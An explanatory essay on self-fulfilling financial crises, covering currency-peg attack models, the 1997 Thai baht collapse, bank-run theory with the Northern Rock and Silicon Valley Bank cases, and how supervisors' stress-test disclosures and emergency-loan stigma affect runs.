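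Reserves can even rise until the peg breaks. *I Don't Want Your Dollars* (Goldstein and Neumeyer, 2026) studies the end of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, when West Germany's central bank was buying dollars to stop the mark from rising. The bank bought about $2 billion in the first three months of 1971, $1 billion in April, $1 billion on 3 and 4 May, and another $1 billion in the first 40 minutes of trading on 5 May. It then abandoned the peg. The paper's model keeps Krugman's mechanism but replaces the floor of zero reserves with a ceiling on the dollars a strong-currency central bank is willing to hold. An analyst therefore has to know which limit applies to judge whether rising reserves are a good sign.

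A more damaging objection is that central banks usually sterilize an attack, meaning that they replace the lost money by buying domestic bonds. The example instead assumes that the money supply shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995) concede in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, a paper prompted by the collapse of the Mexican peso in December 1994, that the standard model offers no guidance when central banks sterilize. If the money supply stays at 1, the shadow rate is 1 + αμ, or 1.2, from the first day, so speculators should attack at once and no such peg could exist. Flood, Garber and Kramer propose a version in which investors also choose between domestic and foreign bonds. The standard formula is therefore a poor tool for dating a real collapse, though its central point, that traders who foresee the end will not wait for it, does not depend on the exact date.

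### Two outcomes at middling reserves

In Krugman's model, the peg is bound to fail, and speculators determine only when. In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, Obstfeld (1995) considered pegs that could survive if nobody attacked them. The version published in a journal in 1996 includes a simple game with two traders, who each hold 6 units of domestic currency. Each trader can keep the money or sell it to the central bank for reserves, at a cost of 1. If the reserves run out, the government devalues and foreign currency rises 50 percent in value. A trader who does not sell has a payoff of zero.

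| Reserves | Payoff to a trader who sells alone | Payoff to each if both sell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1 | −1 | The peg holds |
| 10 | −1 | 1.5 | The peg may hold or fall |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | The peg falls |

With reserves of 20, the central bank would still have 8 left if both traders sold, so neither sells. With reserves of 6, either trader can break the peg alone. With reserves of 10, a trader who sells alone leaves the central bank with 4 and loses the cost of selling. If both sell, each obtains 5 units of reserves, gains 2.5 from the devaluation and keeps 1.5 after the cost. Each trader should therefore do whatever the other does.

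The peg can either hold or fall whenever reserves are above 6 and no higher than 12. A fall in reserves from 20 to 13 leaves the peg safe from attack, while a further fall to 12 makes a successful attack possible without making one certain. Published reserves therefore show whether an attack could succeed, but not whether the traders will attack. In this middle range, a forecast that the peg will hold comes true if both traders believe it, and so does a warning that it will fall.

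The game also shows that selling is not always a strategic complement. With reserves of 10, a second seller raises the first one's payoff from −1 to 1.5. With reserves of 6, a second seller lowers it from 2 to 0.5, because the two must share the reserves. Santos (2011) finds that speculators' actions are substitutes when a model of currency speculation explicitly includes reserves, but complements in related models that leave them out. In Obstfeld's low-reserve case, however, each trader sells regardless of what the other does, so competition for the reserves reduces their profits without saving the peg.

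A crisis can also be self-fulfilling when reserves play no part. *Crises and Multiple Equilibria* (Angeletos, 2013) presents Obstfeld's argument as a game between the public and a government that dislikes both low output and devaluation. If workers and firms set wages in expectation of a devaluation that does not happen, labour is too expensive and output falls. Suppose the government's loss is the square of the output shortfall plus the square of the devaluation. The shortfall is 1 when expectations prove correct, and each unit of unexpected devaluation reduces it by 1.

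If the public expects the peg to hold, keeping it gives the government a loss of 1, and the best devaluation (0.5) gives a loss of 0.5. If the public expects a devaluation of 1, keeping the peg gives a loss of 4, and devaluing by 1 gives a loss of 2. Devaluing therefore reduces the government's loss by 0.5 in the first case and by 2 in the second. If breaking its promise adds a fixed political loss of 1, the government keeps the peg when the public expects it to hold and devalues by the expected amount when the public expects a devaluation.

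In *The Logic of Currency Crises* (1994), Obstfeld pointed out that governments can borrow reserves and have other means of defence, so a peg's survival depends on how much economic pain they will accept to keep it. Unemployment may therefore be a better indicator of danger than reserves. Interest rates are harder to interpret. In *The Economics of Currency Crises and Contagion* (2000), Pesenti and Tille describe lenders who fear a devaluation and charge more for loans, which slows the economy until the government prefers to devalue. The higher interest rate reflects that fear and also helps to bring about the devaluation. Pesenti and Tille note that these models' main weakness is that they do not explain why expectations shift when they do. In *Perspectives on the Recent Currency Crisis Literature* (1998), Flood and Marion also found that some crises may be especially hard to predict with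 the methods then in use.

### Private information and a single threshold

Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, wanted to explain the timing of attacks. They write that, by most accounts, speculators could have broken the European pegs at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peg perhaps a year before the peso fell. They traced the two possible outcomes to the assumption that every speculator knows the exact strength of the economy and knows that all the others know it too.

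A simplified version of their model shows what happens without that assumption. Let θ be the share of speculators who must attack to break the peg, so a higher θ means a stronger economy. Attacking costs c and pays 1 if the peg falls. If θ is zero or less, the peg falls without an attack, and if it is above 1, no attack can succeed. In between, both outcomes are possible when everyone observes θ exactly.

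If each speculator gets a separate reading of θ with an error of up to 0.02, someone who reads 0.50 knows that θ lies between 0.48 and 0.52. But another speculator may have read 0.54, and may therefore think that θ could be as high as 0.56 and that a third could have read 0.58. So they may all know that the economy is sound without knowing that the others know it.

Speculators with very low readings attack regardless of what others do. Those with slightly higher readings expect many others to have very low ones, so they attack too, and the same reasoning applies to the next group up. Similar reasoning works downwards from speculators with very high readings, who never attack. Morris and Shin proved that the two lines of reasoning lead to a single threshold, and speculators attack only if their readings fall below it.

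A speculator whose reading is exactly at the threshold for attacking cannot tell how many others have lower readings, so must treat every share of attackers from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that the share is at least θ, the level needed to break the peg, is 1 − θ, so attacking breaks even when 1 − θ equals the cost of attacking, c. With c = 0.3, the peg falls whenever θ is below 0.7. Raising c to 0.4 lowers this threshold to 0.6, so the model can predict the effect of a tax on currency trading, which a model with two possible outcomes cannot do. The attacks still cause the crises, since at θ = 0.5 the peg would survive if nobody attacked, but an analyst who knew θ and c could predict them.

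### When a public figure brings back several outcomes

Published reserves are a public signal, meaning information that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. Later work by Morris and Shin, Christian Hellwig and others added such a signal to the model. Suppose that the errors in private readings are normally distributed with standard deviation σₓ, and that the public figure has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ_z. There is a single threshold for every possible public reading if and only if

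σₓ ≤ √(2π) σ_z²

In terms of precision (one divided by the variance), the public signal's precision must be no more than about 2.5 times the square root of the private signal's. The condition comes from combining two requirements at the threshold θ*: the share of speculators who attack must equal θ*, and the one on the margin must break even. Together they give

θ*/σ_z² − Φ⁻¹(θ*)/σₓ = k

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and k depends on the public reading and the cost of attacking but not on θ*. As θ* rises, the first term raises the total at the rate 1/σ_z², and the second lowers it at a rate of at least √(2π)/σₓ. The equation has one solution if the second effect is always larger, but it can have three if the public signal is precise enough for the first to be larger at middling values of θ*.

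With private errors of 0.1, there can be more than one threshold only if the public error is below 0.20. Suppose the public reading is 0.5 and an attack breaks even when its probability of success is one half. With a public error of 0.25, the only threshold is 0.5. With an error of 0.15, thresholds of about 0.02, 0.50 and 0.98 satisfy the equation. If the true θ is 0.4, the peg then survives when speculators settle on the lowest threshold and falls when they settle on the highest.

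The public figure in this example is less accurate than each speculator's own reading, but it matters because each speculator can use it to predict what the others will do. If private errors fall to 0.01, a public figure with an error six times as large is still precise enough to allow several outcomes.

In *Crises and Prices* (2006), George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed that a public signal can arise even if officials publish nothing. Before deciding whether to attack, the speculators in their model trade an asset whose payoff depends on θ. They trade on their private readings of θ, so the price, which everyone can see, combines those readings. Random supply of the asset keeps the price from revealing θ exactly. The error in the price is γσ_εσₓ², where γ is the traders' risk aversion and σ_ε is the size of the supply shocks.

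Because σₓ enters as a square, halving the private errors cuts the price error to a quarter. Suppose that private errors are 0.1 and the price error is 0.20, the smallest that still gives a single threshold. If private errors fall to 0.05, the price error also falls to 0.05, but the minimum for a single threshold falls only to 0.14, so several outcomes are possible again. Sufficiently precise private information therefore allows several outcomes when the model includes a market price, whereas precise private information leaves only one in Morris and Shin's model. A central bank that keeps its reserves secret cannot be sure that this removes the public signal, because traders can still watch the forward exchange rate (the price for currency to be delivered later).

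### A laboratory test

Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested these predictions in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Each session had 15 participants, who played 16 rounds of 10 decisions. Each decision was between a safe payment of 20 or 50, depending on the stage of the session, and an attack. The attack paid a number Y, drawn at random between 10 and 90, if enough participants attacked, and nothing otherwise. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in others each participant saw only a private estimate within 10 of it.

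In one version of the game, an attack needed at least (80 − Y)/4 participants to succeed. With a safe payment of 20 and Y visible to all, theory allows both a general attack and no attack for any Y from 20 to 76. If each person instead sees Y with a very small private error, theory predicts that people switch to attacking at Y = 44, where each attacker needs eight others to join. If every number of other attackers from 0 to 14 is equally likely, the chance of having eight or more is 7/15, and the expected payment from attacking is 20.5, just above the safe 20.

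Behaviour differed little between the two kinds of session. Participants who all saw the same Y settled on a threshold rather than swinging between attacking and holding back. Their threshold was lower than the theory of private information predicts, so they attacked more readily. Participants with private readings stayed closer to the prediction. A group's threshold was about equally predictable in both conditions, and changes in the payoffs moved it in the direction the theory implies.

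In this experiment, public information made attacks more likely but did not make them unpredictable. That is reassuring for forecasters, but less so for a central bank deciding what to publish. The experiment probably overstates how predictable real attacks are, because participants had 160 decisions in which to learn each other's habits, while speculators may face a particular troubled peg only once.

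### Thailand in 1997

In the models, a published figure is accurate apart from random error. Thailand's published reserves in 1997 were misleading because they left out dollars the central bank had agreed to deliver later. The Bank of Thailand held the baht near 25 to the dollar. When speculators sold baht in the first half of the year, it defended the currency largely with forward contracts to sell dollars at a fixed price on a later date. These contracts did not reduce reserves until the dollars were delivered.

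A central bank can also refill its reserves with a swap, in which it receives dollars now in exchange for its own currency and agrees to reverse the trade later. Suppose it starts with $35 billion, sells $10 billion to support its currency and then obtains $10 billion through swaps. It still reports $35 billion in reserves, although it owes $10 billion of that.

Thailand's published reserves fell from $38.7 billion at the end of 1996 to about $32.4 billion at the end of June 1997. The official commission of inquiry, chaired by former central bank governor Nukul Prachuabmoh, reported in 1998 that forward commitments had left only about $2.8 billion of the June reserves free. In Obstfeld's terms, reserves looked high or middling in the published figures but were actually very low. The government let the baht float on 2 July. In August, as Thailand entered a loan programme with the International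 Monetary Fund (IMF), the central bank disclosed that it still had $23.4 billion of forward obligations. By January 1998 the baht had lost more than half its value against the dollar.

Concealment may have delayed the collapse, because speculators who believed the published figure had less reason to attack. But the banks on the other side of the forward contracts knew their own trades and could guess at the rest, so the figure probably misled outsiders more than the traders best placed to attack.

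Thailand's budget, in surplus for years, was also a misleading indicator. Pesenti and Tille explain that when investors see that banks and companies are weak, they can expect the government to rescue these firms and pay for it by creating money, whatever the current budget shows. The reserve and budget figures both omitted commitments that had not yet fallen due. Pesenti and Tille put the net outflow of capital from Thailand and the four other Asian countries in the crisis at $100 billion, or 10 percent of their combined output. In their view, weak policies and banks made these countries vulnerable, and self-fulfilling expectations made the crisis worse. In March 1999 the IMF strengthened its data standard to have subscribing countries publish their forward commitments alongside their reserves.

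## Bank runs after public signs of weakness

A depositor at a troubled bank is in much the same position as a trader facing a currency peg backed by moderate reserves, since both do better to leave if enough others leave. Unlike the trader, most depositors do not profit if the bank fails. Many lose money in a run, and they join it because they expect to lose more by waiting.

### How a solvent bank can fail

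*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced the standard model of this problem, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through it with numbers. In the 2007 example, 100 people each deposit 1. The bank buys assets that pay 2 each if held for two periods but only 1 if sold after one period. A quarter of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

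The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If 25 of its 100 depositors do, it sells 32 of its 100 assets to pay them. The other 68 grow to 136, so the 75 patient depositors receive 1.813 each. Cautious people prefer this arrangement to holding the asset themselves, which would give them 1 if they had to sell early and 2 if they could wait.

A patient depositor can also withdraw early and keep the cash. Whether that is wise depends on f, the share of all depositors who withdraw early, because each person who waits receives

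2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f)

| Early withdrawals out of 100 | Payment for waiting | Payment for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 | 1.28 |
| 40 | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| 56 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| 60 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| 70 | 0.69 | 1.28 |
| 79 or more | 0 | 1.28, until the money runs out |

Depositors get more by waiting as long as fewer than 56.25 percent of them withdraw. Someone who expects 25 withdrawals should wait, and someone who expects everybody to withdraw should do the same. Either forecast is self-fulfilling if all depositors share it. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank fails even though none of its assets has gone bad. It sells everything, pays 78 depositors in full and has almost nothing left for the other 22.

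The bank could rule out runs by promising only 1 for early withdrawals, because waiting would then always pay 2. But its depositors would be no better off than if they held the assets themselves. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that a deposit contract that is safe from runs provides no liquidity (the ability to get money out early without a large loss).

Almost anything that changes what depositors expect one another to do can start a run. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a negative government forecast and even sunspots. Diamond adds that a newspaper story about a weak bank could start a run even if many readers knew the story was wrong, since they may expect others to act on it. As with currency attacks, small errors in each person's private information can replace the two possible outcomes, run or no run, with a single threshold that determines which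 one occurs, but a story that everybody sees makes this less likely.

A bank can prevent a run by announcing that it will stop paying after 25 early withdrawals. Patient depositors then know they will get their 1.813 if they wait, so they do not run and the bank never has to carry out the threat. This works less well when the number of people with a real need varies. If 35 people needed their money one year, ten of them would be unable to withdraw it. Deposit insurance avoids the problem because the government promises to pay everyone and can raise taxes to do so. The promise may cost nothing if depositors believe it.

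### Northern Rock, September 2007

On 25 July 2007 Northern Rock, the fifth-largest mortgage provider in the United Kingdom, called its outlook "very positive", according to The Irish Times' *How the Northern Rock crisis unfolded*. The bank depended heavily on borrowing from other banks and investors, and this lending nearly stopped on 9 August. It told its regulator about its funding problems on 13 August, and the authorities spent the next month trying to resolve them in private.

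At 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for and received emergency support from the Bank of England. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* describes what happened next. Officials settled the terms in the early hours of Friday and announced them at 7.00 am. By then, savers had known for ten and a half hours that the bank needed help, but not what help it would get. Long queues formed outside some branches that day. Later the bank's website collapsed and callers reportedly could not get through.

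*Northern Rock panic subsides as savers learn money is safe* (Daley, 2007) reports that savers had taken out £1 billion by Friday evening and that the bank's shares had fallen by 31 percent. On Saturday the regulator repeated that the bank was solvent, but savers were still queuing on Monday. After the stock market closed that day, the Chancellor of the Exchequer announced that the government would guarantee all the bank's deposits. On Tuesday only four of the bank's 76 branches had queues.

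The emergency loan to Northern Rock was meant to reassure savers. It gave the bank cash, but savers also learned from its announcement that the bank could no longer fund itself, and each knew that the others had heard the same news. (The same effect gives emergency loans a stigma, which makes banks reluctant to ask for them.) British deposit insurance gave savers little reason to leave their money in the bank. It covered all of the first £2,000 and 90 percent of the next £33,000, and payment could take months. A saver with £35,000 could lose £3,300. If that saver valued an afternoon at £50, spending it in the queue to withdraw made sense once the chance of such a loss exceeded about 1.5 percent.

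The guarantee made waiting safe regardless of what other savers did. In the straight-line model, it reduced the reaction b, while the loan was meant to reduce the underlying risk a. Withdrawals slowed after the guarantee but did not stop. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) reports that savers withdrew £4.6 billion, about a fifth of retail deposits, over the three days of the run and another £4.4 billion from 18 September to the end of the month. The daily outflow fell from about £1.5 billion to £0.3 billion. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for failing to plan the guarantee in advance, and said they and the bank should have completed and announced the loan within hours rather than days of deciding on it.

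Shin (2009) argues in *Reflections on Northern Rock* that the run shown on television was the aftermath of the crisis. The first run came earlier, when professional lenders refused to renew their loans to the bank. Retail deposits made up only 23 percent of Northern Rock's liabilities in June 2007, down from 60 percent in 1998. Between June and December 2007, wholesale funding (excluding longer-term mortgage-backed bonds) fell from £26.7 billion to £11.5 billion, and retail deposits fell from £24.4 billion to £10.5 billion. At the end of the year, the bank owed the Bank of England £28.5 billion, close to the combined fall in the two.

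These balance sheets cannot show the order of events, because the queues formed during the six months between them. The appeal to the regulator on 13 August, a month before any queue, is better evidence for Shin's argument. He also doubts that the professional lenders left mainly because they feared the others would leave. They were cutting their lending across the whole market as measured risk rose, much as firms under value-at-risk limits sell when volatility rises.

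Northern Rock was vulnerable to such a retreat because its assets were 58 times its common equity, so its owners' stake was 1.7 percent of assets. If lenders had insisted on a stake of 4 percent, the same equity would have supported about £49 billion of assets instead of £113.5 billion. Shin accepts that lenders' fear that others will withdraw makes any such retreat worse, so his account adds to Diamond and Dybvig's.

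### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California held the cash of technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. It had put much of that money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year it had $173 billion in deposits, 94 percent of which had no federal insurance. The bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, a gap nearly as large as its equity of about $16 billion. SVB published these figures, but they did not start a run.

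The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, led by Michael Barr, describes how quickly SVB then failed. On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares. On paper, the new capital would more than cover the loss. But the announcement showed depositors that the losses could become real, and it came on the same day that Silvergate, a bank with many cryptocurrency clients, said it would wind down.

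On Thursday SVB's share price fell by about 60 percent. Venture capital firms advised the start-ups they had funded to move their money, while the bank's chief executive asked clients to stay calm. By the end of the day depositors had withdrawn more than $40 billion, nearly a quarter of the bank's deposits. Management expected requests for over $100 billion more on Friday, and the bank could not move enough collateral to the Federal Reserve in time to borrow what it needed. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning.

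Withdrawals on Thursday and those expected on Friday came to about 85 percent of SVB's deposits. For comparison, the review cites an estimate that Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008. Northern Rock's savers took three days to withdraw a fifth of their money, partly because many had to queue or wait on the phone. On Sunday 12 March, US authorities promised to protect all deposits at SVB and Signature Bank, which had also failed.

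At market prices, SVB's bond losses would have used up nearly all its equity, so it is not a clear example of the solvent bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model. Such a bank may still survive if depositors stay and accept low interest, because the bonds regain their full value at maturity, but the run made this impossible for SVB. Whether SVB was solvent on 8 March therefore depends partly on how long its depositors would have stayed.

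### Evidence from social media and payment data

In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), Anthony Cookson and four co-authors measured how much people posted on Twitter about each US bank before the run, so that the measure could not simply reflect panic over SVB. The third of banks with the most posts lost several percentage points more of their stock market value during the run than other banks. They also had larger deposit outflows in the first quarter of 2023, mostly of uninsured deposits. Hour by hour, heavier posting about a bank preceded falls in its share price, and the effect was larger for banks with big bond losses and many uninsured deposits.

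Measuring exposure beforehand addresses the objection that falling prices cause the posts, but it does not fully rule out that banks with many online followers may have clients who resemble SVB's and would have left anyway. The hourly results also cover share prices, and selling shares does not withdraw deposits from the bank.

In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner used confidential records of payments between banks to find unusually large outflows in March 2023, and identified runs on 22 banks. Only two of these banks failed that month. Share prices had fallen sharply at more than 22 banks, so an analyst who relied on them would have counted too many runs. The payments also showed that large institutional depositors, rather than small savers, drove the runs.

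The two studies are largely compatible, because a few hundred finance directors who follow the same investors online can empty a bank without any general panic. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner also found that the 22 banks that suffered runs were disproportionately publicly traded, and that many banks with equally weak finances suffered no run. Publicly traded banks have a share price that everyone can see, and unlisted banks do not. The researchers treat this pattern as evidence that coordination mattered as well as weak finances, though listed banks may also differ in other ways, such as having larger corporate clients. Most of the 22 banks survived by borrowing and paying more for deposits, not by selling securities.

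### What an early warning method could have seen

Critical slowing down should not appear before a run in Diamond's example. Any forecast below 56.25 withdrawals leads to 25 withdrawals, and any forecast above it leads to 100, so the reaction curve is flat on both sides of a single jump.

| Price of an asset sold early | Expected withdrawals that set off a run | Withdrawals if no run occurs |
|---|---|---|
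| 1.0 | 56 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 38 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 24 | A run is certain |

The bank becomes steadily more fragile as the price falls from 1.0 to 0.7, but withdrawals stay at 25. A rumour that raises expected withdrawals to 28 has no effect at any of these three prices. In the fold that Scheffer and colleagues describe, recovery slows as the unstable state approaches the stable one. Here the unstable state also approaches the stable one, but b stays at zero, so the variance and autocorrelation of withdrawals do not rise.

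This result depends on depositors being alike. If some were more nervous than others, the curve would bend gradually and b could rise before the run. An analyst would still need many observations while b was rising, and SVB's depositors left within two days. The usual method also removes the slow trend from the series, which can discard useful evidence. At SVB, it would have removed the fall in deposits from about $198 billion in March 2022 to $173 billion in December, which happened as start-ups spent their cash.

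Measures of fragility were more useful. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Erica Jiang and colleagues estimated the losses that higher interest rates had caused at some 4,800 US banks. About 10 percent had larger losses than SVB in proportion to their assets, but only 1 percent relied more on uninsured deposits. An alarm set at SVB's level of losses would have flagged about 480 banks. Even if all 22 banks that suffered runs had been among them, more than 95 percent of the alarms would have been false. Adding uninsured deposits to the measure would shorten the list a good deal, but it still wouldn't predict when a run would start.

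Such measures also depend on what the bank reports. Barr's review found that in April 2022 SVB changed its assumptions about how long depositors would stay, and that it had weak grounds for doing so. The change lowered the bank's measured interest-rate risk without altering its bonds or deposits.

The behaviour of professional lenders may give a little more notice. *Who Can Tell Which Banks Will Fail?*, by Kristian Blickle, Markus Brunnermeier and Stephan Luck, examines the German banking crisis of 1931. Ordinary depositors withdrew about as much from banks that survived as from banks that failed, but other banks stopped lending only to the ones that would fail. Northern Rock's wholesale lenders also pulled out before its savers did. But if supervisors published data on this lending every day, savers would read them too, and the professionals' withdrawal could set off a run.

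Recent historical work suggests that runs on healthy banks are less of a danger than Diamond and Dybvig's example implies. In *Failing Banks* (2024), Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner examined more than 5,000 US bank failures since 1863 and found that rising losses and growing reliance on expensive funding made failures substantially predictable. Their review *Bank Failures* (2025) concludes that runs commonly forced insolvent banks to close but rarely destroyed strong ones, which usually survived by suspending payments or getting help from other banks. Part of the evidence is that creditors recovered little after failures, but hurried sales also lower recoveries, so this probably makes the banks look weaker than they were before the run. The finding is still useful to supervisors, who can look for losses years ahead, though it helps less with predicting the week in which depositors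 will act.

Bad news about a bank does not always make depositors leave. In October 2025 Zions Bancorporation, a regional US bank, disclosed a $50 million loss on two commercial loans, and its shares fell by about 13 percent in a day. No run followed. The loss was small relative to its capital, and Zions depended much less on uninsured deposits than SVB had.

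## Bank stress tests and what supervisors publish

Supervisors can inspect a bank's loan files, so they often learn that it is weak long before its depositors do. They then have to decide how much to tell the public. They face this decision every year when they run stress tests, in which they imagine a severe recession, estimate how much each large bank would lose, and check whether its remaining capital would be enough. If they publish the results, investors can see which banks are safe, but a bank with a poor result may face a run.

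### The tests of 2009 and 2011

When supervisors publish stress test results, investors can see which banks are weak and charge them more to borrow. This gives managers a reason to take less risk, an effect economists call market discipline. Without published results, investors may avoid strong and weak banks alike. Publication also lets outsiders check the supervisor's figures, which makes bad news harder to hide.

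The United States ran its first such test in early 2009, on 19 of its largest financial firms, when investors doubted most of them. On 7 May regulators published each firm's projected losses, about $600 billion in total over two years, and told ten firms to raise $75 billion between them. Nine of the ten raised the money privately within six months, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Bank shares recovered after the results, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis.

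But bank shares had been rising since early March, and the government was supporting banks in several other ways. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino used share prices to show that investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. The more a bank's capital gap exceeded what investors expected, the worse its returns were. So publication gave investors new information, though less than the general recovery suggests.

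None of the ten firms suffered a run. The Treasury had promised to supply any capital they could not raise, and it did so for one of them, the car lender GMAC. Creditors who saw a poor result therefore also knew that the firm would soon have more capital, which made the warning self-defeating.

In July 2011 the European Banking Authority (EBA) published its test of 90 banks. Eight failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed easily, with a projected capital ratio of 10.4 percent against a pass mark of 5. By October it could no longer borrow enough to operate. Belgium bought its Belgian arm for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. The test had measured capital, not banks' ability to borrow. The EBA had also let banks value most of their government bonds above market price. In December it used market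 prices and a required ratio of 9 percent, and put the shortfall at about €115 billion.

The July publication still had some value. The EBA released more than 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of each government's bonds, so investors could test the banks against harsher losses than the EBA had assumed. Giovanni Petrella and Andrea Resti found in *Supervisors as Information Producers* (2013) that share prices responded to the results.

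*Runs versus Lemons* (2017), by Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon, offers a reason for the difference between the two tests. A government with enough money to rescue weak banks can risk revealing which ones they are, while a government short of money has to worry that bad news will start runs it cannot stop. In 2011 the euro area had no common fund like the US Treasury's, which fits this account, though two tests are too few to judge it by.

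### How publication can destroy insurance

In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), Jack Hirshleifer showed that accurate information can leave people worse off. Two farmers who fear hail can agree to share any loss. If they first learn from a forecast whose field the hail will hit, the other farmer has no reason to agree. When neither can protect the crop, the forecast's only effect is to prevent them from insuring each other.

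Banks share risk in a similar way when buyers cannot tell their assets apart. Suppose ten banks must each raise 100 this week to repay lenders, and each can do so only by selling a portfolio of loans. Strong portfolios are worth 120 and weak ones 80. Buyers who cannot tell which are which pay the average value for each.

| Strong banks | Weak banks | Average value | Survivors if the supervisor says nothing | Survivors if it publishes every value |
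|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 104 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

If six of the ten banks are strong, all ten survive when the supervisor publishes nothing, but the four weak ones close when it publishes the results. If only four are strong, publishing the results saves those four, whereas all ten would close if it published nothing. In that case, the supervisor can save eight banks by giving a "pass" to the four strong ones and four of the weak ones, because buyers who know the rule will pay 100 for a portfolio with a pass. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, 2018) works out when full publication, silence or a coarse grade like this is best.

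Such a grade is fragile, because if strong portfolios turn out to be worth 118 instead of 120, the average of the eight falls to 99 and all of them fail. Strong banks also lose money, since each sells loans worth 120 for 100, so they will try to prove their strength in other ways. Buyers also have to trust a supervisor who admits that half of the passes go to weak banks.

### The weight people give to a public figure

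Morris and Shin described another drawback in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). An investor wants to judge a bank correctly but may also want to match other investors' judgments, for example because they are the likely buyers if the investor has to sell. Like currency speculators, investors can use a published figure to predict one another, so they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and any error in it moves them all in the same direction.

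Let u be the precision of the public figure, v the precision of each private estimate, and m the importance of matching others, from 0 to 1. Investors give the public figure a weight of u/(u + v(1 − m)), and their average squared error is

(u + v(1 − m)²)/(u + v(1 − m))²

The table uses v = 1 and m = 0.75.

| Precision of the public figure | Weight that accuracy alone would justify | Weight that investors give it | Average squared error |
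|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing published) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

In this example, publishing a figure does more harm than publishing nothing if the figure's precision is below 0.5. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the harmful cases require unlikely values. Whatever the value of m, making the public figure more precise can do harm only while it is less than one eighth as precise as a private estimate. Publishing is always better than publishing nothing if the public figure is at least as precise as a private one.

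Svensson's reply is persuasive for a test based on loan records that no investor has seen. It is less persuasive for the European test of 2011, because investors may have judged the risk of Greek bonds better than the supervisors did. Even an accurate test can be dangerous, because a precise public signal can make several outcomes possible again, as in currency attacks.

### Named borrowers and the stigma of emergency loans

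In February 1932 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a US government agency, began making secret loans to troubled banks. Congress soon required it to report new loans. In August the Speaker of the House, John Nance Garner, released the reports, and newspapers printed the names. The country then had no federal deposit insurance.

The lists left out some banks that had borrowed, so in *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2018), Sriya Anbil could compare the named banks with borrowers whose names stayed secret. The named banks lost 5 to 7 percent more of their deposits. Both groups had needed help, so the comparison removes much, though perhaps not all, of the difference in their underlying health.

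James Butkiewicz (1995) found that the agency's loans reduced bank failures until publication began, and did little afterwards. Joseph Mason (2001) pointed out that the agency also took banks' best assets as security, which left less for depositors. He found that banks did better when the agency later bought their shares. Publication was probably one reason for the loans' poor results, but not the only one.

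Stigma like that of Northern Rock's loan can reinforce itself, because each healthy bank that avoids borrowing makes borrowing a more reliable sign of weakness. Suppose 100 banks could use a central bank loan and 20 of them are weak. If all 100 borrow, a borrower has a 20 percent chance of being weak. If half of the healthy banks avoid the loan, the chance rises to 33 percent, and if only ten healthy banks borrow, it rises to 67 percent. A bank that needs cash may then put off borrowing until it is in serious trouble.

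Olivier Armantier and three co-authors measured this reluctance in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (2015). They compared the discount window, where the Federal Reserve lends to banks on request, with a temporary auction at which many banks borrowed together. At the height of the crisis, banks paid an average of about 0.44 percentage points more to avoid the discount window, or about $340,000 on a 28-day loan of $1 billion.

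The auction reduced the stigma because each bank borrowed alongside others. The Treasury used the same idea in October 2008, when it pressed nine large banks to accept government capital at the same time so that none would stand out. Another remedy is to delay publication. US law now requires the Federal Reserve to publish the names of discount window borrowers, but only after about two years. By then, depositors have little reason to run, and the public can still judge whether the loans were wise.

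### When supervisors act on market prices

A supervisor could also stay silent and learn from investors by watching a bank's share price. This works badly if investors expect the supervisor to act on what it sees. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), by Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford, shows the problem for a central bank that sets interest rates to keep private inflation forecasts at 2 percent. If the central bank succeeds completely, the forecasts stay at 2 percent whatever happens to the economy, and it can no longer learn from them how to set rates.

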